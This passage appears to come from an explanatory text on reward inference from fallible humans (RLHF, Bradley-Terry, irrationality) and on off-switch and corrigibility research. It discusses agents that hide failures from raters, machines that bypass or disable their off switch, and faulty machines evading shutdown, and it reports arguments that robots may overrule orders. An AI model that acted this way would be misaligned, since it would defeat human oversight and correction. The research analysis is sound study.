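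An inattentive teacher probably gives noisier answers, which the Boltzmann-rational model represents as a lower b. Here the questions themselves would lower b, so a designer who asks more of them to average out the noise may add to it. If bored teachers simply start answering yes, their answers become biased rather than just noisier.

The annoyance also showed that people had more to say than the robot's questions allowed. Simone Stumpf and colleagues (2007) showed people paper mock-ups of an email-sorting program and let them respond however they liked. The roughly 500 responses included many kinds of advice besides the correct label. Kaochar and colleagues (2011) had people teach a simulated drone by demonstration, examples or feedback. Nobody taught by feedback alone, and people generally used it only after teaching in another way.

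### Choosing between two clips

By 2017, researchers had good reason to doubt that the rewards people gave had the meaning assumed in reinforcement learning. One response was to ask people for simpler judgments, because a person who can't put a number on a robot's performance can often say which of two attempts was better.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published a model for such comparisons in 1952. Each item has a strength p, and the chance that people prefer A to B is

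p(A) ÷ (p(A) + p(B))

If one writes each strength as exp(r), where r is the item's reward, this becomes

exp(r(A)) ÷ (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula for two options, with b set to 1. A gap of one unit again gives a 73 per cent chance of choosing the better item. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with one unit usually equal to about 174 rating points.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this model to train agents in a loop, without giving them a score.

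1. The agent acts, and the program cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds.
2. A person sees two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal, or says they can't be compared.
3. A neural network assigns a reward to each moment, and training adjusts it so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made.
4. The agent learns to collect the predicted reward, and its new behaviour supplies new clips.

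The researchers noted that people make some errors however obvious the answer is, so they adjusted the formula to assume that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time. The predicted chance of choosing the better clip then never exceeds 95 per cent, and one careless answer distorts the reward estimate less.

Comparisons remove part of the problem of excessive praise. If someone rates every moment 0.4 units too high, two clips of equal length gain the same amount, and the choice between them doesn't change. But comparing clips of equal length can't show whether continuing is better than stopping, and that information could have kept Sophie out of the oven. The agents in these experiments never faced that choice because the researchers had removed early endings, though their reason was that an ending would have given the agent a clue about its task.

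The experiments also included a perfectly rational teacher. For tasks that had a known score, the researchers compared contractors' choices with those of a program that always preferred the clip with the higher score. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents that saw the score. Depending on the task, a human comparison was worth between half as much as one from the program and just as much. On seven Atari games, people's choices often did about as well as 40 per cent fewer choices by the program. The cost of using real people was therefore modest, as one would expect if most of their errors were noise. (Each result for human teachers came from a single run, and one of the researchers did the comparing on two of the robot tasks.)

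On some tasks people were better teachers than the program. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that explores at random seldom overtakes another car, so its score seldom rises. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, which was an error by the standard of the score but helped the agent learn. In Q*bert, by contrast, agents with human teachers failed to finish even the first level, possibly because the short clips were confusing.

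People also had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The early clips had shown only part of what mattered, and nobody was judging the agent's new behaviour. Continued feedback was affordable, since 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work. The researchers put the cost at $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

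"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) also describes training a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves. The robot would have learned any bias in their judgments, and there was no score for a backflip that could have revealed the error. People who rate language models' answers often have no independent score to check their judgments against either.

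## Inferring goals from people who err, 2016 to 2026

Suppose raters compare two answers from a chatbot, and the better answer is worth one unit more than the other. Bradley and Terry's formula predicts that the raters will choose the better answer 73 per cent of the time. If they also choose at random in one comparison out of ten, the share falls to 71 per cent. A machine that fits the formula to these choices slightly underestimates the difference, at 0.89 units, but ranks the two answers correctly.

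Suppose the raters share a bias towards confident answers and choose the worse answer 70 per cent of the time because it sounds more confident. The fitted gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85 units, in favour of the worse answer. The margin of error is about 0.43 units either way after 100 comparisons and 0.04 after 10,000, so more data make the estimate more precise but still rank the worse answer higher.

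The two sets of choices look almost the same, with one answer winning about 70 per cent of the time. The machine can't infer from these choices alone which kind of raters made them.

### Four explanations of one cyclist

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine can infer about a person's goal if it assumes nothing about how well the person pursues it. They described the person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns the reward function into actions:

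behaviour = planner(reward function)

The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistaken habits. The argument assumes that the machine already has a description of what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching the person would give it no new information.

Even this machine can't work out the goal. For example, if a cyclist always rides to work along the canal although the main road is quicker, at least four explanations fit.

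| Explanation | Goal | Planner | How a machine would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | a pleasant ride that doesn't take too long | picks the best route | keep the canal path open |
| Perverse | the opposite, an unpleasant and slow ride | picks the worst route for the goal | send the cyclist down the main road |
| Indifferent | none | takes the canal whatever the goal | do nothing, since no route is better |
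| Circular | to do whatever the cyclist in fact does | picks the best next action | do nothing, since the cyclist already succeeds |

The perverse explanation reverses both the goal and the planner, which leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. More generally, any goal fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the goal and produces that behaviour.

This is worse than the ambiguity Ng and Russell found, where the canal's scenery could be worth 6 units or 600. An observer who knows that the cyclist is rational can narrow that range by watching which routes the cyclist chooses as the options change. These observations can't rule out the perverse explanation, because it predicts the same choices as the rational one whatever the options are.

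Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals to show how large the harm could be. Whatever the machine does, observation alone can't rule out some goal by which its loss is at least half the greatest possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the goal and the planner.

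1. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, by applying the planner to the goal. So no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A programmer who has the behaviour needs only a few more lines to write the indifferent pair or the circular one. Both are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. A sensible pair has to specify how far the person errs in each situation, such as why anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It is probably more complex.
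4. Reversing a goal and its planner takes little more than two minus signs, so the perverse pair is about as simple as the sensible one.

The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and that nobody has found a simple method of inferring goals from behaviour. The argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible pair were very simple, simplicity could not distinguish it from its opposite.

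The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the sensible pair, but they would first have to know which pair is sensible. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help, because the unwanted pairs also have efficient versions. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one can mix the indifferent and circular explanations to meet that requirement.

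### Normative assumptions

Most people would dismiss the perverse cyclist, because nobody plans to get what they least want. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite goals produce the same action without perverse planning. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice matches his bet.

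She may want Bob's money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the unlikely pair. Either way, she acts rationally on what she believes. An observer could tell which goal she has by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she wants the same thing in both games and pursues it sensibly.

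Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like these normative, because they concern what counts as a reasonable goal or a reasonable way to pursue one. People infer one another's goals every day and often agree about them, so they must share some of these assumptions. Giving a machine the same assumptions is the most promising way around the impossibility result.

It is hard to decide whose assumptions to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a choice much like Kahneman and Tversky's gambles for 4,000 and 3,000. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Asking people to judge their own rationality would produce similarly unstable answers.

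This hardly matters for the cyclist, since almost everyone would reject the perverse explanation. It matters more for the pump operator who gives up expected money for certainty. Informed people disagree about whether that choice is a mistake, so a designer who programs the machine to correct it is taking a side.

### Modelling procrastination and false beliefs

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, specified a few likely errors in advance and let a program infer which of them a person was making, along with the person's goal. The modelled person could be wrong about which restaurants were open, or could discount the future hyperbolically. Under hyperbolic discounting,

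present value = value ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, with the delay in minutes. A doughnut worth 10 is three minutes away, and a meal at a vegetarian café worth 18 is five minutes away on the same street. At the start the doughnut is worth 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 and the meal 18 ÷ 6 = 3, so the walker sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal only 18 ÷ 3 = 6, and the walker goes in.

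Evans and colleagues call this walker naive. A sophisticated walker foresees the temptation and takes a six-minute route that avoids the shop, which makes the meal worth 18 ÷ 7 = 2.57, slightly more than the doughnut. Under a Boltzmann-rational model, which leaves out temptation, the naive walker appears to have wanted the doughnut all along, and the sophisticated walker's detour has to count as a mistake.

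In one test, the program analysed three trips by the same walker, two ending at a doughnut shop and one at the café after a detour. It calculated a 59 per cent probability that the walker preferred the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts.

Evans and colleagues then showed the same trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent said that the walker preferred the café. The reported margin was 7 points either way, so this result is hard to distinguish from an even split. Their other experiments gave clearer results. When 120 people rated possible explanations of single trips, they rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive route and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without knowing what the walker knew, and the three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that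 the program rated highest.

The researchers had drawn the walks themselves, so there was no real walker whose preferences could be used to check the inferences. The agreement is evidence that the program's normative assumptions about temptation and ignorance match people's, but not that those assumptions are true.

### Learning the biases from data

Because nobody can list every bias in advance, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to have a neural network learn the person's planner from examples. The impossibility result meant that they still needed assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks, and tried two additions to this assumption. In one, they gave the network the person's goal on some of the tasks, much as engineers knew the goal when they told an operator to keep a needle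 centred. In the other, they gave it no goals, but started with a planner trained to be optimal and adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

They tested this on simulated people moving around random grids, where some squares carried rewards and others penalties. The score is the percentage of the maximum reward that a machine earned by pursuing the goal it had inferred.

| Simulated person | Exact planner, assumed optimal | Neural planner, assumed Boltzmann-rational | Neural planner, learned with some goals known | Neural planner, learned with no goals known |
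|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 98 | 74 | 87 | 89 |
| Overconfident | 98 | 71 | 82 | 87 |
| Short-sighted | 88 | 77 | 81 | 83 |
| Random errors only | 9 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| Overconfident, with random errors | 9 | 84 | 79 | 86 |
| Average of all 12 kinds | 72 | 80 | 90 | 86 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But the exact planner, which assumed that people were optimal, did very well with people who were biased but made no random errors (first column). It failed when random errors appeared. On these grids a biased person usually reached the best square anyway, so the bias did little to hide the goal. The experiments were therefore a weak test of whether a machine can learn to correct for bias.

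Shah and colleagues judged that the benefit of learning was smaller than the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network's approximation. In the version with no known goals, the score fell from 86 per cent to 3 per cent when they did not start from an optimal planner. The machine predicted people's actions better than before, but the goals it inferred were almost useless, as one would expect from the impossibility result.

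### When errors reveal more than rational behaviour

If a perfectly rational cyclist always takes the canal route, an observer can infer only the minimum value the cyclist places on its scenery. The observer can learn more from a cyclist who sometimes takes the main road by mistake, provided the observer knows how careless the cyclist is, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how much the choice matters to the cyclist.

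Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that many systematic errors can also help a machine infer a person's goals, provided that it models the errors correctly. They simulated people who were short-sighted, too optimistic or prone to overrate their control over events, among other biases. For every bias except one based on prospect theory, there was at least one setting at which the machine, given enough data, learned more than it did from a rational person.

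In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into traffic, and the machine had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had, which takes two bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever the reward function, and so revealed only 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the reward function gave enough weight to speed, and so revealed one bit.

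The advantage disappears if the machine has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues had it treat systematically biased people as Boltzmann-rational, it often did worse than if it had kept its initial guesses. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because the larger one is too far away for them to consider. The machine infers that the distant reward can't be much larger, whereas its initial guesses would have left that possibility open.

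An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a machine given the type of error the person made, but not its strength, did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. However, all of these people were simulated, and each had a single bias with a known formula, whereas real people have several biases at once, including some that nobody has described.

### How small an error in the model is small enough

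Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that even a small error in the model can lead to a large error in the inferred goal. When actions vary continuously, as with a steering wheel, it is possible to construct, for any set of observed actions, a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose goal the machine gets badly wrong. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the observed actions.

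That is an unlikely coincidence, and Hong and colleagues' more hopeful result excludes it. If the probabilities of people's choices change smoothly enough with their goals, then on average

squared error in the goal ≤ (2 ÷ c) × error in the model

where c measures how sharply the choices depend on the goal, and the model's error is a standard measure of the distance between predicted and actual probabilities. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the error in the goal. The condition roughly requires that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better never makes them switch. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that break it, but in their experiments, including some with real people's play in a moon-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the goal.

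The guarantee places only a loose limit on the error in the goal inferred from the raters who like confident answers, because the model predicts their choices poorly. A Bradley-Terry model with the true values predicts that they will choose the worse answer 27 per cent of the time, but they choose it 70 per cent of the time.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also objected to how Hong and colleagues measured the error in the inferred goal. A reward function whose values are all tiny is numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in reverse order. Skalse and Abate instead used a distance that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies alike. They concluded that very mild errors in the model of the person can cause very large errors in the inferred goal.

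*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an earlier paper by the same two researchers, showed that a model of perfectly optimal behaviour is not robust to any misspecification, whereas the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to many kinds. But their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that neither model is robust to a wrong discount rate (how much less the person values later rewards) or to a wrong account of what actions lead to.

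Suppose an operator can service a pump now for €1,000 or let it fail next year at a cost of €1,200. The operator values next year's euros at 80 per cent of today's, so the failure counts as only €960 now, and the operator puts off the service. A machine that assumes a figure of 95 per cent will mistake this impatience for a lack of concern about the pump, and infer that the failure would cost the operator less than €1,053.

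The two groups' results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues show that the average error is bounded under certain conditions, while Skalse and Abate ask what a designer can guarantee. Hong and colleagues' hopeful result is a good reason to keep improving models of people, but not to let a machine pursue an inferred goal without anyone checking the outcome.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

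A person can mislead a machine without making any error of reasoning. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they had no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will wrongly infer that people value flashy packaging. In the worst case, a robot that is wrong about a person's options infers the opposite of their goal.

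*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) examines a similar problem in RLHF, the training of a model on people's ratings. In one example, an AI agent installs software and a rater sees only the log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages, so an empty part of the log may mean success or a hidden failure. The rater's judgement depends on how probable they think a hidden failure is.

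To see what this does to training, suppose that a success is worth 5 and a failure −5. The rater then values a clean log at

5 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 5 − 10p

A rater who thinks that one clean log in ten hides a failure gives a clean log 4 and a visible failure −5, so the agent learns to hide its failures. Greater suspicion doesn't prevent this unless the rater is certain that every clean log hides a failure. If installations fail half the time and the agent hides every failure, a perfectly rational rater assumes that half of clean logs hide one and gives a clean log 0, which is still higher than −5.

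So replacing the rater with an ideal reasoner would not fix the training. As with the valve light at Three Mile Island, the remedy is to show the person what actually happened, here by keeping a log that the agent can't edit.

### Theorems and tests of 2025 and 2026

Some recent theorems state more exactly what an observer can infer under a given assumption. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) studies competitive games in which players choose better moves more often than worse ones. An observer can work out both the players' goals and how rational they are if the overall scale of the rewards is known in advance, the players don't simply choose at random, and their play varies enough to separate the possible goals. Under these conditions, the observer can tell a careless cyclist who loves the canal from a careful one who slightly prefers it. The result doesn't cover bias, because it assumes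 that all the players' errors are random.

Economists have a parallel problem with beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices alone can't separate what people want from what they expect to happen, a result that economists and computer scientists had reached in several forms by 2002. Economists often address this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The paper calls this a strong assumption. An alternative is to infer beliefs from cases where the goal is obvious, such as a tennis player serving to win a game.

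Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, examined the comparisons used to train chatbots. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

default + attention × true difference in value

The default is whatever pulls raters towards one answer before they have weighed its merits, such as a familiar format. Raters who attend fully choose the better of two answers 60 per cent of the time when the answers differ by 0.4 units, and so do raters with a tenth of the attention when the answers differ by 4 units. A machine given only the choices therefore treats a serious hidden flaw as a trivial difference. Even when raters choose the better answer more often than not, the machine needs a hundred times as many labels if their attention is a tenth as strong, so collecting more labels is an expensive remedy.

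Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when most raters judge every pair correctly. Suppose A is the best of three answers and C is the worst. B and C have the same layout, so C's faults are easy to see next to B, but A is laid out differently and is hard to compare with either.

| Comparison (100 of each) | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 55 |
| A against C | 55 |
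| B against C | 80 |

A wins 110 total votes and B wins 125. When every pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by their total votes, so it ranks B first even though A beat B head to head.

These votes do at least show signs of a problem. If a single score explained them, the first and third rows would imply that A beats C 83 per cent of the time instead of 55. Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and found more than chance would explain. Uneven attention is one possible cause. People's preferences might also really be circular, or different voters might have judged different pairs of models on different questions.

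Xing's other test used simple perceptual comparisons with recorded response times and eye movements. How closely choices followed the real difference varied sixfold between people. Response times also carried information about the size of the difference that single choices did not, so a designer could learn more from the same raters by recording how long they take.

A default that all the raters share is harder to detect. If everyone adds 1.85 units for a confident tone, the better answer's one-unit lead becomes a deficit of 0.85, as in the example of the biased raters. If they add it in every comparison and attend equally to all of them, the votes are perfectly consistent, and the formula fits them exactly but counts the bias as part of the reward. To find the bias, someone has to check a sample of the answers by a method that doesn't rely on the raters' impressions.

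## Whether a machine should defer to a person who errs, 2016 to 2026

A person may tell a machine to stop even after it has inferred what they want. The machine may have misjudged the goal, or the person may be making a mistake. Whether the machine should obey depends on how likely each is to be wrong and how serious each mistake would be.

In a 1951 radio lecture, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines under control by "turning off the power at strategic moments". But a machine that is switched off can't achieve its goal, so almost any goal gives it a reason to disable the switch. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it is switched off.

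### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would leave its off switch alone. The machine's only goal is to serve a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know. It is considering an action worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the machine, which moves first, knows only its possible values and their probabilities.

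| The machine's move | The person's move | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | none | U |
| Switch itself off | none | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | allow it | U |
| Propose the action and wait | switch the machine off | 0 |

A rational person allows the action when U is zero or more and otherwise presses the switch. Waiting therefore pays max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. If E stands for the average over the machine's beliefs, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The best the machine can do without waiting is max(E[U], 0), and

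E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and zero, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and zero. The machine therefore never loses by waiting, and it gains if it thinks U could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from a 2019 book by Russell, one of the game's inventors. A software assistant estimates that booking an expensive hotel could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to its owner, Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice agrees 60 per cent of the time, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

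The argument works only if the person's answer depends on U, because a person who pressed the switch at random would give the machine no information about U.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the person gives the wrong answer with probability e in either case. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

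Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so the machine should wait only if the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4. If the machine is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e and acting is worth 9, so the limit falls to 0.05. When the person is wrong one time in ten, waiting therefore has a higher expected value in the first case, and acting without the person has a higher expected value in the second.

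When the possible gain and loss are equal, the limit on human error is the machine's chance of being wrong, so the limit falls as the machine becomes more certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a machine with no doubt should defer only to a perfectly rational person. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car's task is already clear, and it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

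More generally, a machine that would otherwise act should wait if

e ÷ (1 − e) < (chance of harm × size of harm) ÷ (chance of gain × size of gain)

If the bad outcome in the second example were −100 instead of −10, the right-hand side would be 5 ÷ 9.5, and the machine should wait for anyone who errs less than 34 per cent of the time. The machine has much less reason to wait when its estimate of the harm is small.

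People can also err more in one direction than the other. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows for separate error rates on good and bad actions. (Its main theorem has the wrong probability in the last term, but the proof has the right one.) Separate error rates matter a great deal for automation bias. Suppose the earlier machine, which is 95 per cent sure and has 10 to gain or lose, has one of two supervisors.

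| Supervisor | Good actions stopped | Bad actions stopped | Value of waiting | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves nearly everything | 0% | 10% | 9.05 | 9 |
| Cautious | 10% | 100% | 8.55 | 9 |

The machine waits for the supervisor who approves nearly everything but bypasses the cautious one, who would have caught every bad action. So a machine may leave its off switch enabled because the person rarely uses it.

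Wängberg and colleagues modelled an erring person as someone who sometimes wants the opposite of what is good for them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, called this counterintuitive. In their model, people have trouble telling similar options apart, so they err mostly when the choice makes little difference. With only two options, the two models give the same result for any given error rate, but that rate changes with the stakes differently in each.

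Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also used the Boltzmann-rational model, which assumes that the more serious an error is, the less likely a person is to make it. A machine built on this assumption would readily defer to people on serious matters. But the assumption poorly describes the operators at Three Mile Island, whose serious mistake came from a rule they had learned in training.

For normally distributed beliefs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for how much the machine gains by waiting:

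gain = variance of U × average sensitivity − |mean of U| × chance that the person overrules the machine

Sensitivity is how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U. The second term is what the machine would lose if the person overruled it at random. A designer could strengthen the incentive to wait by making the machine less sure than the evidence warrants, but this makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

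The game also assumes that asking does not reduce utility. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results require this assumption. For the machine that is 95 per cent sure, even a perfect supervisor adds only 0.5 to expected utility, so the machine would act without asking if asking reduced utility by 1. The game further assumes that the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a machine with another source may disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

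### Obedient robots and robots that infer

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) asked when a robot should follow orders of any kind, not just orders to stop. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual driving by accident.

In a model by Milli and colleagues, a person gives a robot an order in each round. An obedient robot carries out the order, while an inferring robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then does what is best by that estimate. They proved that the best inferring robot, if its model of the person is correct, does at least as well on average as the obedient one. The two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational.

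If a person orders the better of two routes on 80 per cent of days and the worse one by mistake on the rest, an obedient robot takes the worse route one day in five. After a hundred orders, a robot that infers the person's preference from them can identify the better route with near certainty and takes it every day. In simulations, the inferring robot's eventual advantage was larger when people were less rational, but it took longer to appear because their orders were less informative.

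This advantage depends on the errors being random. If the person misreads the map and orders the worse route on 80 per cent of days, the obedient robot still takes the better route one day in five. An inferring robot whose misspecified model treats the errors as random noise will never take the better route.

Milli and colleagues tested two other faults in the model. Misjudging how rational the person is did no harm when the robot picked the preferences that made the observed orders most probable. Leaving out something the person cares about was worse. Suppose a robot carrying soup can go slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its model assumes that people care only about speed, with each extra unit of speed equally good or equally bad. Under this model, the best choice is always slow or fast. If the owner orders medium speed because she wants the soup quickly but without spills, no preference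 in the model explains her order, and the robot will not follow it.

In the simulations, robots whose models were missing features like this disobeyed more than they should have, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant features in their models were more obedient than necessary but eventually did as well as possible. It is therefore safer to give a robot too many possible explanations of an order than too few.

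Milli and colleagues also gave the robot a way to detect missing features. It obeyed the first ten orders and checked, for each one, whether preferences fitted to that order alone would have led it to take the ordered action. If they often would not have, it kept obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary inferring robot when features were missing and equally well when none were. The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

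### Faults that the machine cannot detect

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, pointed out that such a check can fail along with the rest of the machine. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person chooses the good one every time, the robot counts each of its predictions as correct, and then it does the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will pass the check but never shut down.

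Carey's main example is a machine that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The person knows which. In one machine out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because it scores both possible outcomes above the safe one. The −50 outcome therefore happens in 5 per cent of cases and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the person would be better off without the machine.

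Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no more reason to obey a shutdown order than any other order. The proof about waiting doesn't apply either, because it requires the machine's beliefs about U to be correct. This machine's beliefs are wrong, and no order can correct them.

If engineers hard-wire the machine to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut down any machine that disobeys, for an average result of 0.9. However, the faulty machine may find a way to avoid the shutdown button. Carey considered rewarding it for shutting down, but a large enough reward makes the working machines shut down too. A reward equal to what the machine would otherwise have received works if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the button brings even a small benefit, such as spare parts.

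Carey wanted a small shutdown module that would work even if the rest of the machine was badly wrong. Engineers could verify the module because a few hundred lines of code are much easier to check than every belief a machine might form about people. The machine would also need an incentive to keep the module.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that a machine can do better by sometimes bypassing even a perfectly rational person.

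In one example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The machine has code that works on one of the versions, and only the machine can detect which. The four combinations are equally likely.

| Her system | Result of running code for 1.0 | Result of running code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

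If the machine always asks, the person should refuse when she has version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree when she has version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. They do better if the machine runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0. She gives the same answers, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75.

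The best solution is for the machine to tell her which code it has. She can then approve only the two combinations that work, which gives an average result of 2, and the machine can always ask. But Garber and colleagues proved that letting the machine tell the person more, within limits, can make it ask less often. Giving the person more information can have the same effect. In a version with three operating systems, the machine always asked a person who could see only the first digit of the version number, but sometimes bypassed one who could see the whole number. The average result rose from 1 to 1.33.

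These bypasses are good for the person as measured by the game's payoffs. They become a problem if the payoffs leave out something she cares about, such as being asked before a machine changes anything on her computer.

### Neth's objections

Neth asked what the machine must be like for the proof to hold. In one version of the hotel example, the assistant estimates that the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, which gives a 90 per cent chance that she wants it. Booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so the assistant should book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2 per cent. This limit is far below the 10 per cent chance that she doesn't want the booking, because an unwanted booking loses her only 5 on average, while a wanted one gains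 her 45.

A noisy telephone line could produce that many errors, and so could people who lie about what they want or deceive themselves. An engineer could build the assistant to ignore these possibilities, but it would then misunderstand people in other tasks.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared their proof to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under certain conditions, free information never makes a decision worse on average. Neth replied that learning is different from deferring, so a machine can assign value to human feedback and still ignore it. At an error rate of 2 per cent, the assistant will book the hotel whatever Alice says, so it loses nothing by hearing her answer, but it loses about 0.3 by committing itself to do as she says.

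Good's conditions may also fail. The machine must maximise expected utility and be certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly when evidence arrives. A machine designed to give extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could be misleading. Revising probabilities exactly also takes too much computation in large problems. Neth argues that a machine that is not certain it will revise them correctly can sometimes rationally refuse free information.

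One reply is that a machine with good reason to distrust an answer should not defer to it. Neth accepts this for a machine with sensible starting beliefs. But the game was supposed to save designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right starting beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. Neth concludes that weak assumptions about the machine apply widely but guarantee little, and that the strong assumptions needed for a guarantee may not hold for real machines.

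The objections show that deference is not guaranteed, but not how often it would fail. An unwanted hotel booking does little harm. Neth's more serious case, also from Russell, is a machine that fixes the climate but permanently turns the sky orange. If a machine could do something like that, even one failure to ask would be unacceptable.

### Deferring without relying on the person's judgement

The alternative is to make the machine accept a stop order even when it calculates that the person is probably wrong. The argument for this is that the machine's confidence may itself be what is wrong. Suppose an action will either gain 10 or lose 100, the machine is 99 per cent sure of the gain, and the person errs 20 per cent of the time.

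| How often the action is really good | Value of acting | Value of always deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 99%, as the machine believes | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| 60% | −34 | −3.2 |

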